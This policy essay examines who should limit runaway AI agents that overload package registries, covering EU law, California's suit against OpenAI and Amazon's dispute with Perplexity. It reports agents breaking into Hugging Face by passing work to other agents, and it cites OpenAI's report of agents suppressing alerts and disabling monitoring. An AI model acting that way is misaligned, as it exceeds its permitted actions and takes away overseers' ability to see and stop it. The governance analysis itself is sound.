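| Cloud company | Shut down machines | Who rents them | Earns more from heavy use | Can't easily tell useful work from a runaway job |
| Payment company | Decline or cap payments | Amount and payee | Wants to avoid fraud losses | No control over free actions |
| Standards body or joint group | Agree on common rules | Its members' experience | Members want lower costs | Often can't make anyone comply |
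| Government | Compel and fine | What companies report or investigators find | Protect the public | Slow |

A service's operator can usually act first, but it sees only its own traffic. If a group of agents sends 500 requests an hour to each of 40 services, each operator sees a modest number of requests, although the total is 20,000 an hour. The model's developer may be the only company that could notice the total, because its model issues the instructions for all those requests.

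A developer is therefore in the best position to do a broker's job, but it has a weaker incentive to do it. When a loop in Claude Code cost a deployer at least $16,000 in five hours, most of that money was revenue for the developer. The developer also has some reason to stop such loops early, since doing so may keep its customers longer. But when a busy agent is useful to its deployer and a burden to a registry, neither the developer nor the deployer gains by slowing it down.

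The developer also can't stop an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, once somebody else is running it on computers they control. If the deployer rents those computers, the cloud company can still switch them off, but that may also take down a customer's website running on the same machines. Cloud companies are better placed to pass on complaints. Sonatype knew many heavy users only by their internet addresses, but the cloud company that owned an address would usually know whom to bill for it.

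Payment companies can set a much more precise limit, but only on spending. A card with a $200 limit would have stopped the four agents that ran up $47,000 in eleven days, if each charge had gone to the card as it arose. It would not stop an agent that publishes hundreds of packages for free.

The deployer can set the tightest limit. An agent whose task is to publish one release needs permission for only one. A registry can't apply that limit to everybody, because some publishers have good reasons to release ten versions in a day. The deployer's limit should therefore apply first, with the operator's looser limit as a backup for deployers who forget to set one.

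### Joint groups and technical standards

The Rust Foundation (2026), which supports the Rust programming language, announced on 6 May 2026 that it was a founding member of the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, also joined. The Linux Foundation hosts the group, where registry leaders can work on shared approaches to funding, governance and infrastructure.

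Registries have good reasons to cooperate. A company that builds software in several languages may overload several registries through the same faulty build system, and each operator would have to trace the fault separately. A shared list of contacts, or a common format for warnings that reach a person, might have spared JetBrains some of its 12 blocks at Maven Central. Registries could also jointly recognise trusted security teams, so that a team fighting a worm didn't have to apply to each registry for a higher limit.

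However, the group is a forum and has nothing like the SEC's power to make exchanges follow a joint plan. OpenSSF expects the right strategies to vary by registry. That is sensible, since Maven Central has a company behind it and others depend on donations, but it makes common limits less likely. If the registries also agreed on common prices, they might have to answer to competition authorities.

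Technical standards can pass a limit from one party to another, but someone still has to choose the limit. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes two standards already in development. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside tools and data, and its authorisation system builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. Agent2Agent, which began at Google, lets agents from different companies find each other and communicate. A deployer could in principle give an agent a credential that allows one release and expires after an hour, and the registry would enforce those limits even if the agent ignored its instructions.

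A voluntary standard can gain legal force over time. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a 2024 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes the use of industry standards to judge negligence in its list of open legal questions about agents. If most deployers used expiring credentials, a court might well consider whether a deployer that didn't was negligent.

### Labels and limited lifetimes

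Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worried early about agents that people start and then forget. In a July 2024 Atlantic article, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, he proposed labelling agents' activity and limiting how long they can run.

Zittrain's second idea, borrowed from the internet, was that an agent could stop after a set time or number of actions. Every packet of data carries a number that falls by one each time a router passes it on. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet, so lost packets can't circulate forever. He also suggested more scrutiny for agents that are meant to last or to have large effects, much as cars need licence plates and bicycles don't.

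The limit works only if agents can't get around it by starting others. Suppose each agent may take 500 actions and start ten more agents. If every new agent gets its own 500 actions, those ten can take 5,000 actions in total, and the hundred they start can take 50,000. If all the agents must share the original 500, the total never exceeds 500. Even this stricter rule would not have ended the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents passed their work to others that OpenAI had launched separately with their own budgets.

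In the podcast episode *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024) discussed how to put such controls into practice. Privacy remains a difficulty, as it does for signed requests. At a later workshop that Zittrain helped organise at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, participants were still asking whether agents should have "license plates" and how anonymous the plates should be.

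Other researchers doubt that watching agents is enough. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies to AI agents the economics and law of people who act on others' behalf, such as employees and brokers. Employers can watch employees, offer them bonuses or threaten to dismiss them, but Kolt argues that such methods may fail with AI agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. He still wants agents to be visible, and argues for new technical and legal systems to make them so.

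*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes limiting an agent's agency instead of its running time. The paper divides agency into three measurable properties: how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then require tests for these properties and set lower limits on them in sensitive fields. This might catch an agent that keeps looking for a way around every refusal, which a time limit would stop only when it expired. But it depends on measuring those properties reliably from inside a model, which an operator can't do with a stranger's agent. A time limit is much cruder, though a registry can enforce one today by letting credentials expire.

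### What EU law requires

Three EU laws bear on the question, and none of them sets a general speed limit for agents.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. The Act also requires AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure, to keep logs and to let the people overseeing them interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. An amendment postponed these high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus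 on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

An ordinary coding agent that publishes packages is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the stop button won't be compulsory for it even then.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to minimise their products' harm to the availability of other services. This comes close to a rule against overloading shared systems, and could arguably cover a bug like the one in VS Code that multiplied failed login requests to GitHub in August. The Act treats non-commercial open-source software much more lightly.

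DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since 17 January 2025. Banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms must test their systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave an important technology supplier. A bank stays responsible for its duties even if a supplier's agent carries them out. EU supervisors can also directly oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on. The 19 they named in November 2025 include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. DORA would help a bank survive the sudden shutdown of its agents, a situation that Breeden's questions about backup systems bring to mind, but it doesn't protect a code host from the bank's agents.

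These laws cover developers, software makers and banks, but not deployers who run a general-purpose agent on somebody else's system. EU trading law fills the same kind of gap for trading firms by requiring each firm to limit the messages it sends, without setting the same limit for all of them. It would be fairly easy to write a similar rule requiring large deployers to set a limit, record it and show that something outside the agent enforces it.

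### California's case against OpenAI

The US has no general federal law on who must limit an AI agent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers, but not ordinary deployers, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Most disputes therefore fall under older law, where the outcome may depend on what a defendant knew or intended. It is unclear how to apply that test when an agent does something nobody asked for.

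On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Local governments in California have also used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint.

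Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

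OpenAI answers that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

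The warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen since late May support the state's argument that the company should have expected trouble. But foreseeing that agents would misbehave falls short of foreseeing that they would attack another company. OpenAI's point about other labs is a weak defence of its own precautions, but a good argument for a rule that covers everyone, since a court order would bind only OpenAI.

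The state wants an order that changes OpenAI's practices, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The size of the penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the maximum would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a million users OpenAI had misled, the penalty would be $5 billion. The first figure would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, so the order would then matter much more than the penalty.

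The case may also affect what companies publish. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that what they disclose will be used against them in court. But the state also complains about the incidents OpenAI left out, so withholding incidents would be risky too. A legal duty to report every serious incident would remove most of companies' discretion over what to disclose.

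OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of these agents. Even a clear win for California may therefore do little to settle the most common question, which is who pays when a customer's agent, running on OpenAI's model, floods a registry.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to decide such cases in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The law should put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The aim is to minimise

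cost of precautions + cost of the accidents that still happen

so a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents isn't worth taking.

Suppose an agent misreads a confirmation message from a registry as an error, and publishes a faulty package again and again overnight. Other people's systems install the new versions and break. This happens ten times a year and costs those people $200,000 each time, or $2 million in all. One developer made all the agents, which 10,000 deployers use. The figures are invented:

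| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $0 | 0% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Deployers | Each sets a release limit | $1 million | 80% | $0.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Developer | Limit built into the agent | $0.2 million | 90% | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Registry | Limit on each account | $0.4 million | 95% | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

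The developer can most easily prevent the harm here because it can set one default instead of relying on 10,000 people to change a setting. The registry's limit catches slightly more, but it also delays some legitimate publishers.

Suppose a quarter of the runaway agents use open-weight models that the developer can't control. The developer's default then prevents only 67.5% of the harm (90% of three quarters), and the total cost rises to $0.85 million. The registry's limit applies to every account, whatever model is behind it, so the registry becomes the cheapest cost avoider at $0.5 million.

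When each incident costs $200,000, the registry's limit is enough, and adding the developer's default would raise the total to about $0.63 million. But if each incident cost $2 million, the registry's limit alone would leave a total of $1.4 million, and using both precautions would reduce it to about $0.9 million if they fail independently. Similarly, trading firms, brokers and exchanges all check orders because a single failure can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

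Calabresi's principle is harder to apply when deciding who should pay for harm. Many registries are run by charities, and one that had to pay for every faulty package might close or stop accepting work from strangers. It makes more sense for the registry to impose the limit and for a deployer or developer to pay for harm the limit fails to prevent. Liable deployers could in theory insist that developers build in better limits, but most accept standard terms. The developer should therefore pay when a missing default caused the harm, and the deployer should pay if it had switched the default off.

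Insurance could cover losses that small deployers can't pay for themselves. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes premiums that depend on how much agency a system has. An insurer might also charge less for an agent with a release limit, which would give the deployer a reason to keep the limit on. But the insurer would need data on past losses to set those premiums, and little exists so far.

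By this standard, the Hugging Face case is unusually easy. OpenAI ran the agents, had seen earlier warnings and could shut the jobs down, so it could have prevented the attack more cheaply than Hugging Face could have defended against it. That supports the view that OpenAI should bear the cost, but it doesn't settle whether consumer law and public nuisance are the right way to make it pay.

### When the operator has a rival agent

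Operators should usually act first, but they may use a limit to keep competitors out or to sell exemptions. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, raises the concern about competitors, and Sonatype's paid tier for publishers raises the concern about exemptions.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Amazon complained that the assistant posed as a person using Google's Chrome browser and that criminals could hijack it to steal customers' data, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court put the ban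 on hold before it took effect.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which covers people who access a computer without authorisation. So the outcome depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how the assistant works:

1. The user tells the assistant what to buy.
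2. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click, and the browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. On 4 August 2026 the appeals court overturned the injunction, reasoning that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically correct.

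The judges kept the ruling narrow, saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. An operator may therefore have a stronger claim against its own customer than against the company that built the customer's agent. This is awkward because Perplexity, not the shopper, can change how the assistant identifies itself.

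On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The courts have yet to decide whether Amazon's terms can keep such agents out.

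Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Unlike Comet, Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so the argument that only the user accesses Amazon may not protect Meta as well.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that agree to take part. The comparison is reasonable, and a shop has good reason to want to know when software is placing orders. But Amazon also has a lot to lose from agents that ignore its advertising. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in the previous year, around a tenth of the total. Perplexity told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" for those advertisements. PPC Land's *Amazon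 demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested "Buy For Me," a feature that buys from other companies' websites.

Both motives can be real, and a court can't easily separate them. The limit's effects are easier to examine. None of the complaints described here is that agents overloaded Amazon's servers, and a rate limit would not have addressed them. A ban on every outside agent also goes further than security requires if some identify themselves and handle passwords safely.

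Blanket bans also weaken the case for signed requests. PPC Land reports that in August 2025 Amazon changed the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid so that it excluded bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Such a ban is easy to enforce against agents that identify themselves. If sites block those agents while disguised ones get through, developers will have good reason to disguise theirs.

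Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, accepts that operators need legal power to fend off attacks, but expects that they "will overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have". *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues against letting large platforms control agents. If each big shop allowed only its own agent, customers would have to use the seller's software to compare prices.

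Stock exchanges have similar conflicts, but they can't change their rules quietly. IEX needed the SEC's approval to protect some orders from faster traders, and Citadel Securities could challenge that approval in court. A registry or online shop that restricts agents usually faces no such review.

Large operators could adopt part of that process without a new regulator. They could publish their limits, apply them equally to their own agents and set the price of an exemption close to the cost of the extra use. Someone outside the sales department should hear appeals. An operator must be able to block a runaway agent immediately, so the review should come afterwards. If the block is still in place a week later, the operator should have to explain why.
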